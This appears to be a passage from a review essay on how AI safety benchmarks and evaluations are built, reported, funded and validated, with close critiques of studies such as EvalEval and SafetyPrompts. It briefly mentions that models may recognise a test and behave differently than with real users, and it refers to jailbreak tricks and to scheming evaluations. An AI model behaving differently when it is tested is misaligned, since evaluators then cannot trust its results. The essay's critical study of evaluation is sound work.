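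The results in the other categories are less striking. Hsu and colleagues thought that foreign filters were unlikely to recognise Taiwan's political insults, but Granite Guardian scored a perfect 1.00 on political manipulation. Local knowledge is useful for deciding what to test, but it doesn't reliably predict what a model will miss. The comparison also favours Breeze Guard, because the same team chose the six categories, wrote the test and trained the filter on those categories. With only 200 harmful prompts in total, each category's score is based on a few dozen examples. The study is good evidence that Granite Guardian has a blind spot, but weaker evidence that local filters are better in general.

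Other comparisons suggest that local content matters, though they rarely isolate its effect. Mustafa and Wu cite FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark that draws on ideas such as harmony and benevolence. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 53% of FLAMES prompts, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese benchmarks. But FLAMES also uses trickier prompts, so culture may explain only part of the difference.

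In Korea, Lee and colleagues cite two studies with results opposite to their own. One found that culturally adapted prompts led to more harmful answers than direct translations. The other used new questions about sensitive Korean history and social issues, some with images, and also found more failures. Lee and colleagues think the new topics and images help explain why the second study differs from their own, which changed only the names and settings of existing threats. If they are right, tests adapted in this way can't replace tests about local harms.

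Local tests cost more, which helps explain why they are rare. AfriHate needed more than 20 institutions, and RTP-LX paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt prompts into 28 languages. Local authorship also has its own biases. About two thirds of the contributors to AraSafe, an Arabic benchmark with prompts from eight countries, came from Egypt.

### Do tests miss what their authors don't know?

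*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues that what a safety test omits depends on the background of the people who write it. Any benchmark starts from a list of harms, attacks and settings. The people who write it choose what they know, which today usually means the English language and American or British law. An automated tester can search that list faster and more cheaply than a person, but nothing prompts it to look for what is missing. Gaikwad concludes that the field needs evaluators from the places where people use the systems, and that automation cannot replace them.

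The argument draws on medicine and cryptography. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration excluded women who could become pregnant from most early drug trials, so researchers had little evidence about doses and side effects in women. In cryptography, experts spent years checking the mathematics of bank security, while most cash machine fraud exploited faulty installation and human procedures. In both cases the tests were sound for what they covered, but more of the same tests would not have revealed the problem.

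Gaikwad accepts that it helps when developers fix problems that users report after release, but points out that databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news in English. Harms to people whom that news doesn't cover may never enter the process.

Gaikwad names three results that would count against the argument:

- An automated tester that works only from an English-centred list finds local harms outside the West as often as local evaluators do.
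- The harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread randomly across languages and jurisdictions.
- Incident reporting shows no bias by language or access, and developers deal with harms in other languages as quickly as with those in English.

As a first test of the second point, Gaikwad translated 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, an English benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, then tested Llama-3.1-8B on the originals and the translations. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other languages (9.3%) were unsafe. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 0.13%, according to a statistical test.

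That probability is too low, because the test treats the 375 prompts as independent although they are the same 75 prompts in five languages. The labels are also doubtful, because a small version of Llama Guard classified the answers as safe or unsafe and no native speakers checked the labels. In UbuntuGuard, a larger version of Llama Guard scored only 38% when everything was in an African language. Gaikwad acknowledges that the labels are unverified and presents the experiment as evidence that a gap exists, not as a measure of its size.

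The experiment shows that a model may handle the same listed harm differently in another language. Even with perfect labels, it would not show that benchmarks omit local harms, because every request came from an English benchmark. The first of Gaikwad's three results would test for such omissions more directly. Researchers could give an automated tester an English list of harms and ask it to find problems in a chatbot used in Taiwan, while local evaluators looked for problems without a list. If the automated tester also found the cash-machine scam, the case for local evaluators would be considerably weaker.

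## Who builds evaluations and who reports the results

If a test reflects what its writers know, as Gaikwad argues, it matters who writes it. Academics and non-profit staff produced 69 of the 144 datasets in SafetyPrompts (47.9%) without a co-author from industry. Mixed teams produced 45 (31.3%), and companies alone produced 30 (20.8%). Röttger and colleagues conclude that universities and non-profits drive most of the work, but people at companies helped build 75 of the datasets, slightly more than half. Companies also write private tests, so their share of all safety tests is probably larger than their share of the open ones.

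A few institutions contributed to many of the datasets. The 144 datasets have 156 author affiliations between them, and 101 of these (64.7%) appear on only one dataset. Stanford University and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, have 15 datasets each. UC Berkeley has 14, and the University of Washington and Meta have 13 each. Anthropic has 9, Microsoft 7 and Google 6. Sixteen of the twenty most prolific institutions are American, and Röttger and colleagues think this concentration partly explains the shortage of tests in languages other than English.

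A single paper can change these rankings considerably, because each dataset counts once for every institution its authors belong to. Röttger and several Stanford researchers co-wrote the paper on safety training that supplied six datasets. That paper probably accounts for six of Stanford's 15 datasets and six of the 11 from Bocconi University in Italy, where Röttger works.

An affiliation also reveals little about who controlled the work. In July 2025, government AI safety institutes from several countries tested AI agents together. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and its staff co-authored the report. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and that Kenya's tasks ran on systems Kenya did not control. The paper found no record of Kenya running a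 model in any of the network's three published exercises. Canada, a wealthy country, has no such record either, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

This division of work can affect the results. Automated scoring in the July exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff who could best spot errors in Kiswahili had little control over the scoring tools, and no Indian institute took part.

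Developers use few of the open datasets when they release a model. Röttger and colleagues read the release publications of 29 leading models in mid-2024 and found results on only 14 open safety datasets, six of which appeared just once.

### What the EvalEval study measured

The EvalEval study, by Reuel and colleagues, examines what developers and others publish about seven kinds of social impact: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators.

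Between July and October 2025, the team collected the reports that developers published when they released 186 models, along with 248 later sources. Of those later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 from developers writing about their own models. In the other 20, developers tested both their own models and their rivals'. The study counts results on a rival's model as third-party, so some third-party results come from developers with a stake in the comparison. The team left out joint evaluations with groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute because these mostly concern dangerous capabilities, which are outside the seven categories.

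Each report received a score from 0 to 3 in each category:

- 0: it reports no evaluation.
- 1: it mentions the subject vaguely, for example by saying that the developer checks for bias.
- 2: it gives a concrete result but too little about the method.
- 3: it gives enough detail for a reader to understand the result in context.

For environmental and financial costs, a report could earn 1 point just for naming the hardware, since a reader could estimate the costs from that. Sixteen volunteers scored the reports. On 390 items that two of them scored independently, the two scores were identical 85.4% of the time.

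First-party reports scored 0.77 on average and third-party reports 2.64. Reuel and colleagues describe the third-party work as more rigorous, but the scale measures how fully a report describes a test. A badly designed test would also get 3 points if the report described it fully.

### How much of the difference is silence

The two averages are not directly comparable, because the team collected the reports in different ways. It searched for third-party papers one category at a time, using words such as "bias" or "carbon", and kept only peer-reviewed work. It also searched for leaderboards. A paper found this way gets a score only for the category it covers. A developer's release report gets a score in all seven categories, with a zero for each one it doesn't mention. Suppose a developer and a university publish the same detailed test of bias and nothing else. The university's paper averages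 3, while the developer's report averages 3/7, or about 0.4.

The appendices contain enough data to estimate this effect. Of the 1,302 scores given to the 186 release reports, 873 (67%) are zeros. Without the zeros, the first-party average rises from 0.77 to about 1.8, and the difference from the third-party average shrinks from 1.87 points to about 0.8. More than half of the headline difference therefore comes from what the release reports leave out.

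The next table applies the same correction to each category. Both columns of averages are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures, and the first covers only reports published at release.

| Category | Release reports that don't mention it | Average of those that do | Third-party average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 67% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
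| Environmental costs | 59% | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Privacy | 83% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 1.5 | No entries |

In five categories, developers who report something still give less detail than third parties do. On financial costs they give slightly more.

Peer review probably explains part of the remaining difference. Journals and conferences rarely accept a paper that doesn't describe its method, so peer review removes many of the third-party reports that would have scored 1 or 2. Papers that test many models also count many times in the average. The 231 sources with third-party results produced 2,719 scores, an average of about 12 each, so one thorough paper can raise the overall average considerably.

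Reuel and colleagues also ran a regression to check whether the difference persists among otherwise similar models. In simplified form, the model is

log [P(score ≥ k) / P(score < k)] = η − c_k

Here c_k is the threshold for reaching score k, and η is the sum of the effects of first-party status, the year, the type of developer, its location and whether the model's weights are public. The coefficient for first-party status ranges from −2.22 for financial costs to −4.66 for unequal performance. If a third-party report had a 90% chance of scoring at least 2, a comparable first-party report would have about a 49% chance for financial costs and about an 8% chance for unequal performance.

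These effects are large, but the regression also scores anything unreported as zero, so it can't correct for how the team found its sources. The paper's main text says the difference persists in all seven categories, but the appendix supports this for only six. The exception is labour, which had no third-party entries to compare with, and the estimate for it could plausibly be strongly negative or strongly positive.

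Which average matters depends on the question. Someone choosing a model with only the developer's report learns nothing about what the report omits, so for that reader the average should include the zeros. The first-party average is then about 0.56, even lower than 0.77, because 0.77 includes reports that developers published later. OpenAI, for example, published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after its release. For comparing how well developers and outsiders describe the tests they do report, the averages of 1.8 and 2.64 are fairer.

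### The decline in environmental and bias reporting

The study gives average scores at release for each quarter. Combining them by year gives the following figures.

| Year of release | Models | Environmental costs | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2022 | 17 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

These figures score a lack of reporting as zero throughout, so the problem with the headline comparison doesn't affect the trend. Reuel and colleagues date the fall in environmental reporting to after the third quarter of 2023, but the yearly averages show the largest drop between 2022 and 2023 and another in 2025. Bias reporting fell less and may have recovered a little. Its average for the third quarter of 2025 was 1.09, though only 11 models came out then.

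Part of the decline could come from new developers that never reported much. But some established developers also report less than they used to. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release that the study covered. Reporting by Google and Anthropic has declined similarly.

Reporting on labour was never common. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mention the people who label data or moderate content.

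### The reasons developers give

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about these patterns. One, at a for-profit company, said that bias is not a priority and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another called the environment a touchy subject and thought companies stay silent because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

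The same motives can encourage testing. Release reports mention sensitive content more often than any other category, and interviewees explained that a chatbot producing offensive text can quickly damage a company's reputation. A university researcher added that toxicity fits how companies already manage risk, whereas bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation.

Some interviewees blamed practical obstacles instead, such as a shortage of staff and of good tests. Reuel and colleagues accept this explanation for privacy and labour but not for environmental costs, because developers used to report those more often. The explanation is only partly convincing for labour, since a company can state how many people label its data, where they live and what it pays them without any new test, and the study's appendix lists three existing sets of standards for such work.

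The interviews are good evidence that these motives exist, but not of how common they are. The paper describes the interviewees as representatives of developers, but two were university researchers and one worked for a civil society organisation. Seven of the ten were in the United States, and the others in Canada, France and the United Kingdom. The team found them through its own contacts. It also showed them charts of the trends before asking for explanations, which may have encouraged them to explain a decline they hadn't noticed.

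### Why outsiders test some models more than others

Third parties most often test American models, followed by Chinese ones. Reuel and colleagues attribute this mainly to popularity. Results about widely used models matter to more people and probably find more readers. One interviewee also pointed out that some regions have fewer resources for evaluation.

The sample contributes to the pattern. The team drew its models partly from leaderboards and other lists that favour well-known systems, and 148 of the 186 models come from North America or East Asia. Even if researchers had picked models from this list at random, most of their tests would have been on models from those regions.

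The study also gives averages for each developer, counting a category with no third-party tests as zero. This makes the comparison with developers' own reports much fairer.

| Developer | First-party average | Third-party average | Third-party entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | 2.11 | 242 |
| Alibaba | 0.33 | 1.94 | 216 |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | 1.66 | 184 |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | 1.52 | 66 |
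| AI21 Labs (Israel) | 0.29 | 0.43 | 3 |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 0.86 | 0.43 | 1 |
| EuroLLM (European consortium) | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1 |

Third parties have published far more evaluation results for Alibaba's models than the company has, but for G42 and EuroLLM, the developer's own report covers more than all third-party work combined. Third parties therefore fill gaps in developers' reporting mainly when a model is popular.

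Chinese models receive much less scrutiny before release. As of December 2025, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of a Chinese system before its release (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). The many published tests of Alibaba's models don't contradict this, because anyone can download and test an open-weight model after its release.

### Facts that only developers have

Outsiders can test a chatbot for bias by asking it questions, but they can't find out this way who labelled its training data. Developers control that information, as well as information about where the data came from and how much computing power and money the training took.

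Open weights help with some of this, because a researcher who has them can run the model and measure its electricity use, though not the electricity already spent on training it. Third parties produced 18 environmental entries about Alibaba's models, which all have open weights, and none about Anthropic's, which are all closed. But open weights don't guarantee attention, since third parties produced no environmental entries about DeepSeek's open models either.

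Sometimes the developer doesn't have the information to report. One interviewee complained that some providers of computing power won't even reveal the postcode of a data centre, and a model's environmental impact depends partly on where it runs.

Outsiders and developers may also mean different things by the same category. Under financial costs, a third party may report the cost of completing a task with a finished model, which it can work out from the bill. That figure doesn't include what the developer spent building the model. The nearly equal scores for financial costs therefore don't mean that third-party reports could replace the developer's.

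A map with few entries on labour or training emissions mostly reflects what developers choose to publish. Researchers could write many new benchmarks without filling that gap.

### The interests of the mapmakers

The people who map evaluations often build tests or models themselves, or work for companies that do. The first DeepMind map, for example, came from a company that develops the kind of models these evaluations test. Its compilers may have known of internal tests they couldn't cite, and a company might prefer to present gaps as a problem of the whole field. But the gaps they reported don't obviously make Google look good, and later reviews by other teams support parts of their findings.

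SafetyPrompts includes datasets by its own compilers, such as XSTest and SimpleSafetyTests. The compilers started with datasets they already knew, so they were certain to include their own work but could have missed other people's. This hardly affects the overall figures, but it may help explain why Bocconi is the most prolific institution outside the United States. One of the four compilers worked at a company, Contextual AI.

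Reuel and colleagues disclose that some members of their coalition, EvalEval, including co-authors, contributed to models or evaluations in the study, and say they treated all of these the same way. EvalEval names Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the University of Edinburgh as its hosts. Hugging Face and EleutherAI are also among the developers in the study. Their release reports scored 0.43 and 0.61, close to the average of 0.56, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. One senior author receives part of his funding from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, among others.

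Another interest, less visible in the scores, is that many of the co-authors evaluate other people's models, and the paper recommends more funding and better access for people who do this work. The headline comparison makes these evaluators look better than a like-for-like comparison would. There is no reason to think this was deliberate, and the team published the data and code that let others check it. EvalEval now also runs a database that separates developers' own results from third-party ones.

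### How money and access shape outside evaluations

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that third-party evaluators need both access to a model and permission to assess it. They usually have to get these from the developer. The report lists their lack of commercial ties to the developer as one of their advantages, but some evaluators do have such ties.

When developers choose and pay their evaluators, an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could try another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. The comparison shows how such a system can fail, but it isn't evidence that AI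 evaluators have already given in to the same pressure. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a common fund and have no say in who evaluates them. They work for evaluation organisations, which could gain from this proposal.

Some evaluators refuse such payments but still depend on developers in other ways. In early 2026, METR stated that it had not accepted funding from AI companies but had used "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Elizabeth Barnes of METR explains that several companies provide free access for research even when METR isn't conducting a particular evaluation.

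Developers can withdraw free access, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. They don't document a case of this, and it would be hard to detect from outside. Many of them work for evaluators, so they know these relationships well but also stand to gain from a larger role for auditors.

Specialised safety evaluators probably employ only a few hundred people full-time, so they can't assess everything. They prioritise systems that seem risky and work that will teach them something, such as trying a new kind of access. A company that offers unusual access may therefore attract more scrutiny than one that offers little. When companies share private information, evaluators mostly look at biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and at deception.

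The best-documented examples of dependence come from Africa, where Adan and colleagues examined 12 evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Masakhane, an African research community, designed the Uhura benchmark and used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI provided free credits, and several co-authors were affiliated with a model provider. The credits may have influenced which models the team tested, but there is no evidence that they did.

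Among the other projects in the study, IrokoBench relied on five short-term sources of credits and AfroBench on credits from two providers. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant. SAfriSenti, a South African project, used university hardware and some rented computing, with no outside funding. Adan and colleagues judged only the last two highly independent.

That result follows partly from their definitions, as they acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. But however independence is defined, temporary credits may leave teams unable to repeat their tests when new models appear. None of the five projects that benchmarked models' capabilities documented computing resources beyond the current project.

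Limited computing power isn't always what keeps researchers from building evaluations. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a fetal ultrasound study that researchers in Barcelona ran on a single consumer graphics card. The African co-authors received credit for collecting images but didn't design the evaluation or do the analysis.

The type of access also affects what researchers test. Testing the chat window that ordinary people use takes more engineering than testing through a programming interface, and *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* warns that researchers will therefore neglect it.

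## What a count of evaluations hides about their quality

A category that has many evaluations on a map may still be poorly tested, because a count gives every evaluation the same weight. A dataset copied from an older one counts as much as an original, and so does a dataset that nobody uses.

### Tests made from older tests

More than half of the 2024 datasets in SafetyPrompts reuse older material, and ten contain nothing else. Every prompt in QHarm comes from a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. Reuse is common outside safety too. In *Measuring What Matters* (not the study of AI ethics measures with the same title), Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 42.6% reused data from existing ones.

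Suppose a category contains five datasets of 200 prompts, and four of them each include 100 prompts copied from the fifth. A map would show five datasets and 1,000 prompts, but only 600 would be distinct. If the copied prompts are badly worded, the same fault affects all five results. A model trained on the original dataset would also have an advantage on all five.

Reuse can improve a test, since a later team may remove faulty prompts or keep only the hard ones. Röttger and colleagues see reuse as a sign that the field is maturing. Bean and colleagues recommend that anyone who reuses data explain the changes and report how models score on the old and new versions.

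Newly written tests can resemble each other as well. Of the 102 datasets from 2023 and 2024 in SafetyPrompts, 21 consist entirely of prompts that a language model wrote, most often a version of GPT-3.5. Datasets written by the same model may have similar patterns in their prompts even if they have no prompt in common.

### Which tests people use

Model developers and the makers of large benchmark suites use a small part of the safety evaluations that exist. Of the 29 model releases that Röttger and colleagues examined in mid-2024, 16 reported at least one quantitative safety result. Thirteen of those used at least one open dataset, and the other three used only the developer's undisclosed data. The nine popular suites they examined, which each bundle many tests, contain 26 open safety datasets, 17 of which appear in only one suite.

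| Dataset | Year | Model releases, out of 29 | Suites, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 8 | 4 |
| BBQ | 2022 | 6 | 3 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2020 | 3 | 3 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 2022 | 3 | 2 or fewer |
| ToxiGen | 2022 | 3 | 2 or fewer |

At least three of the 14 open datasets used in the model releases are also among the 26 in the suites, so at most 37 of the 144 datasets in SafetyPrompts appeared in either place. At least 107 appeared in neither. Some of those came out after the review of model releases, and academic papers may use others.

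The five datasets used most often in model releases are old, although more than two thirds of the catalogue dates from 2023 or later. RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen test how a model completes a snippet of text, which is not how people use a chatbot. Developers often present TruthfulQA as a test of capability rather than safety.

The suites also cover different risks. TrustLLM, the broadest of the nine, tests for malicious requests, bias and values, but not for flattery or knowledge of chemical weapons. Another suite, the Evaluation Harness, tests for both, so two developers could each run a respected suite and learn about different risks.

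Solanke sorts the 195 benchmarks in AISafetyBenchExplorer into four tiers: popular (7), high complexity (68), medium complexity (94) and low complexity (26). The tiers mix popularity with complexity, because a widely cited benchmark counts as popular however simple it is. A benchmark's tier is therefore a poor guide to its quality.

### Neglected benchmarks

AISafetyBenchExplorer records activity in each benchmark's online repository on a separate sheet. Solanke reports 137 stale GitHub repositories and 96 stale Hugging Face datasets, or 70% and 49% of the 195 benchmarks. The paper does not define "stale", so a reader can't tell whether it means six months without a change or two years.

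The percentages are also hard to interpret because many benchmarks use only one of the two sites. Half the datasets in SafetyPrompts are on Hugging Face. If the same is true of Solanke's catalogue, about 98 of its benchmarks have a dataset there, and the 96 stale ones would make up nearly all of those.

An inactive repository may be harmless, since a benchmark's questions are meant to stay the same. But the scoring code can stop working with newer software, and a company may withdraw the model that the benchmark uses as a judge. If the questions have leaked into training data, somebody has to write new ones.

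ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, an issue of a newsletter about Chinese AI, describes a clearer case of neglect. It checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks after their launch and found a lack of follow-through. After releasing SuperCLUE-Safety in September 2023, the team behind it posted updates on its other benchmarks at least weekly but nothing more about the safety benchmark.

Solanke also worries about peer review and states that 36% of benchmarks are available only as preprints, which no journal or conference has reviewed. The paper's summary of the catalogue lists 46 preprints, which is 24% of the 195 benchmarks. The 36% figure probably leaves out benchmarks with no recorded venue, as the accompanying chart does. If so, about 128 benchmarks have a recorded venue and 67 don't, and the true share of preprints could be anywhere from 24% to 58%, depending on how many of those 67 are preprints.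 In SafetyPrompts, the share is 19%.

Peer review does not guarantee quality. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that almost all had a weakness in what they measured, how they measured it or what their authors concluded.

### One name, several scores

Two benchmarks may use the same name for scores that measure different things. Solanke's sheet of metrics therefore records each metric's formula, its method and any departure from the usual definition. Solanke then groups metrics with similar names and rates how badly comparing the names alone would mislead a reader, with "safety score" in the worst group.

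NESSiE's score is the share of safe replies, while CASTLE, which tests whether a model's answers are safe for particular students, combines several components with equal weight. A model that leaks one secret in five scores 80% on NESSiE. A model would also score 80% on a five-component metric like CASTLE's if it got full marks on four components and failed the fifth every time. MedSafetyBench, a medical benchmark, gives its components unequal weights, so a similar pattern of failures could produce a different score.

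Whether a high refusal rate is good depends on the dataset. It is good on the Chinese dataset called SafetyPrompts, where the requests are harmful, and bad on OR-Bench, where they only look harmful.

The reverse problem also occurs, when several names refer to nearly the same measurement. NESSiE's three scores, for instance, all come from the same replies, so counting metrics overstates the variety. The audit shows that names can mislead, but Solanke has not counted how often either problem occurs across the catalogue, and lists this as a limitation.

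### Passing, failing and degrees of harm

Safety engineers assess a risk by how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do. Yu and colleagues find that most of the 210 benchmarks they examined fall short of that standard. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result is a proportion of passes and failures, so a mild insult and usable instructions for a weapon each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those justify their scale, for example by citing earlier research or an industry standard.

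Most benchmarks also give little information about how precise their results are. Yu and colleagues found that 198 of the 210 (94%) acknowledge uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. Yu and colleagues do not report how many calculate it. Bean and colleagues found that 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Sampling error matters most in small tests. If a model refuses 89 of 100 harmful requests, the 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate runs from about 81% to 94%. Another model that refuses 93 may be no safer. The interval is also valid only if the requests are a random sample of those the model will receive, which is rarely true of a benchmark.

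### From refusal rates to risk in use

Yu and colleagues show how a benchmark result can be combined with data on real use:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in the category

The refusal rates come from AIR-Bench 2024, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The figures below are for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Estimated harmful replies per 100,000 requests of all kinds |
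|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |

The refusal rates for sexual content and violence differ by about four percentage points, but the estimated frequencies differ almost tenfold, mostly because requests for sexual content are 7.5 times as common.

Yu and colleagues also write that whole systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in risk, but these figures don't support that. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus have overall refusal rates of 84.7% and 84.4%. Adding up the four categories gives about 1,160 harmful replies per 100,000 requests for Sonnet and 2,000 for Opus, or about 70% more. Even the highest total among the 20 models is about four times the lowest. A tenfold difference would require something else to vary, such as the number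 of users, as in the estimate of harm to teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health.

Yu and colleagues count every reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, and assume that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses those in the benchmark. They acknowledge that WildChat's users may also be unrepresentative, and offer the numbers as an illustration of scale.

A second calculation adds severity by estimating what copyright violations might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten requests. It multiplies five numbers:

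- GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on copyright requests in HarmBench, using known tricks for getting past safeguards: 0.6%.
- The share of real requests that use such tricks: about 1%.
- The share of copyright complaints that lead to a lawsuit: about 0.2%.
- The platform's requests per year: 3.65 million.
- A typical court award: $31,591.

Multiplying the five numbers gives about $14,000 a year, which Yu and colleagues round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. An award near the bottom of the usual range ($345) would make the result about $150, and one near the top ($2.9 million) would make it about $1.3 million. The typical award is a midpoint on a logarithmic scale, so the long-run average cost would be higher than $14,000. A benchmark supplies only the first of the five numbers, and the last one matters far more here.

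### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Better scoring does not help if a benchmark measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Of the 445 language model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined, 78.2% define what they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concern something researchers disagree about, such as harmlessness. Just over half of the benchmarks (53.4%) offer evidence of validity. Only 8.1% concern alignment, the category that includes harmlessness, so these figures describe language model benchmarks in general.

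Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models in a similar order. Desai and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, around 0 if unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks with the same label varied widely and were often near zero or negative.

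The scoring method also affected how models ranked. In an analysis of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing an answer and scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. Benchmarks that use a language model as judge tended to agree with each other, which suggests that they partly measure how well a model's style suits the judge.

The bias test BBQ was the second most popular dataset in the releases that Röttger and colleagues examined. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by accuracy on BBQ gives results closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. BBQ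 also has a separate bias score, but developers report accuracy more often, and recent commercial releases often include no other result on bias. A map that counts these releases as tested for bias may therefore be counting tests of reasoning.

Desai and colleagues point out that weak correlations don't prove the tests are bad, because bias in hiring and insults about religion may be different problems. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, so a buyer can't assume that a good result on one bias test will carry over to another.

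Some labels were well supported. OR-Bench results agreed much more closely with those of other tests of excessive refusal than with those of tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the two kinds of refusal test provide different information and a developer needs both.

### Tests that every leading model passes

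A valid test becomes less useful once the best models all get nearly the same score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls this saturation and measures it in 60 widely used benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation. New benchmarks were not much less likely to be saturated than old ones. The share with high or very high saturation was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old.

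Safety tests saturate too. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined four datasets from Stanford's HELM Safety suite that might measure whether models refuse harmful requests. Three were saturated, and the fourth, HarmBench, combines different kinds of harmful behaviour in one score. On some HarmBench items, models from different developers gave different results even when they had the same general tendency to refuse. Averaging the four datasets would hide both problems.

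Saturation means different things on different tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* points out that if a benchmark is valid, saturation can mean that models have solved the task. That would be good news on a refusal test, at least for the kinds of request it contains, but bad news on a dangerous capability test. Once every leading model scores near the top, a developer can no longer use the test to argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous.

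The usual response to a saturated benchmark is to build a harder one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) instead looks for ways to get more information from existing benchmarks. With either approach, a model may still recognise the test and behave differently than it would with a real user.

### What simple benchmarks still do well

Yu and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful and reveal vulnerabilities. The Taiwanese benchmark has only 400 prompts, but it showed that Granite Guardian catches few local scams. Simple tests are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. A model that gives dangerous instructions in reply to 10 of 100 prompts has a problem, even if 10% is an imprecise estimate of its failure rate. A model that gives none in reply to 100 prompts could still fail on up to about 3% of similar prompts, at the usual 95% confidence level.

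Pass/fail scoring suits some harms. For example, an assistant either reveals a door code or doesn't, so a five-point scale would add nothing. When severity varies, a scale helps only if its levels are meaningful, and 22 of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity give no principled reason for their levels.

Fixed questions also make comparison easier. When two models answer the same prompts, a researcher can examine the cases where only one failed. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that even a saturated benchmark may work as a coarse filter. If a new model fails a test that its rivals all pass, its developer has a good reason to investigate.

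More thorough methods take more resources. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end processors, and Yu and colleagues warn that resource-intensive assessment could widen inequalities between research groups. But some improvements take few resources, such as the estimates of harmful replies per 100,000 requests, which required only existing refusal rates and data on what people ask chatbots, with no new benchmark.

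## Safety tests that companies run but do not publish

A map can include a test only if somebody has made it public. A company may never run the test, or may run it and report nothing. It may publish a result but omit the method or redact parts of the report. It may also publish a full report on a version of the model that its customers no longer use.

### Tests that companies never ran

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on safety. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, searched the documentation of each company's flagship model for tests of five dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming and other misalignment, and manipulation. It found no description of a safety test for 23 of the 45 combinations of company and danger. For DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and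 Mistral, it found none for any of the five dangers, which accounts for 20 of the 23. The other three are xAI on automated research, and OpenAI and Meta on manipulation.

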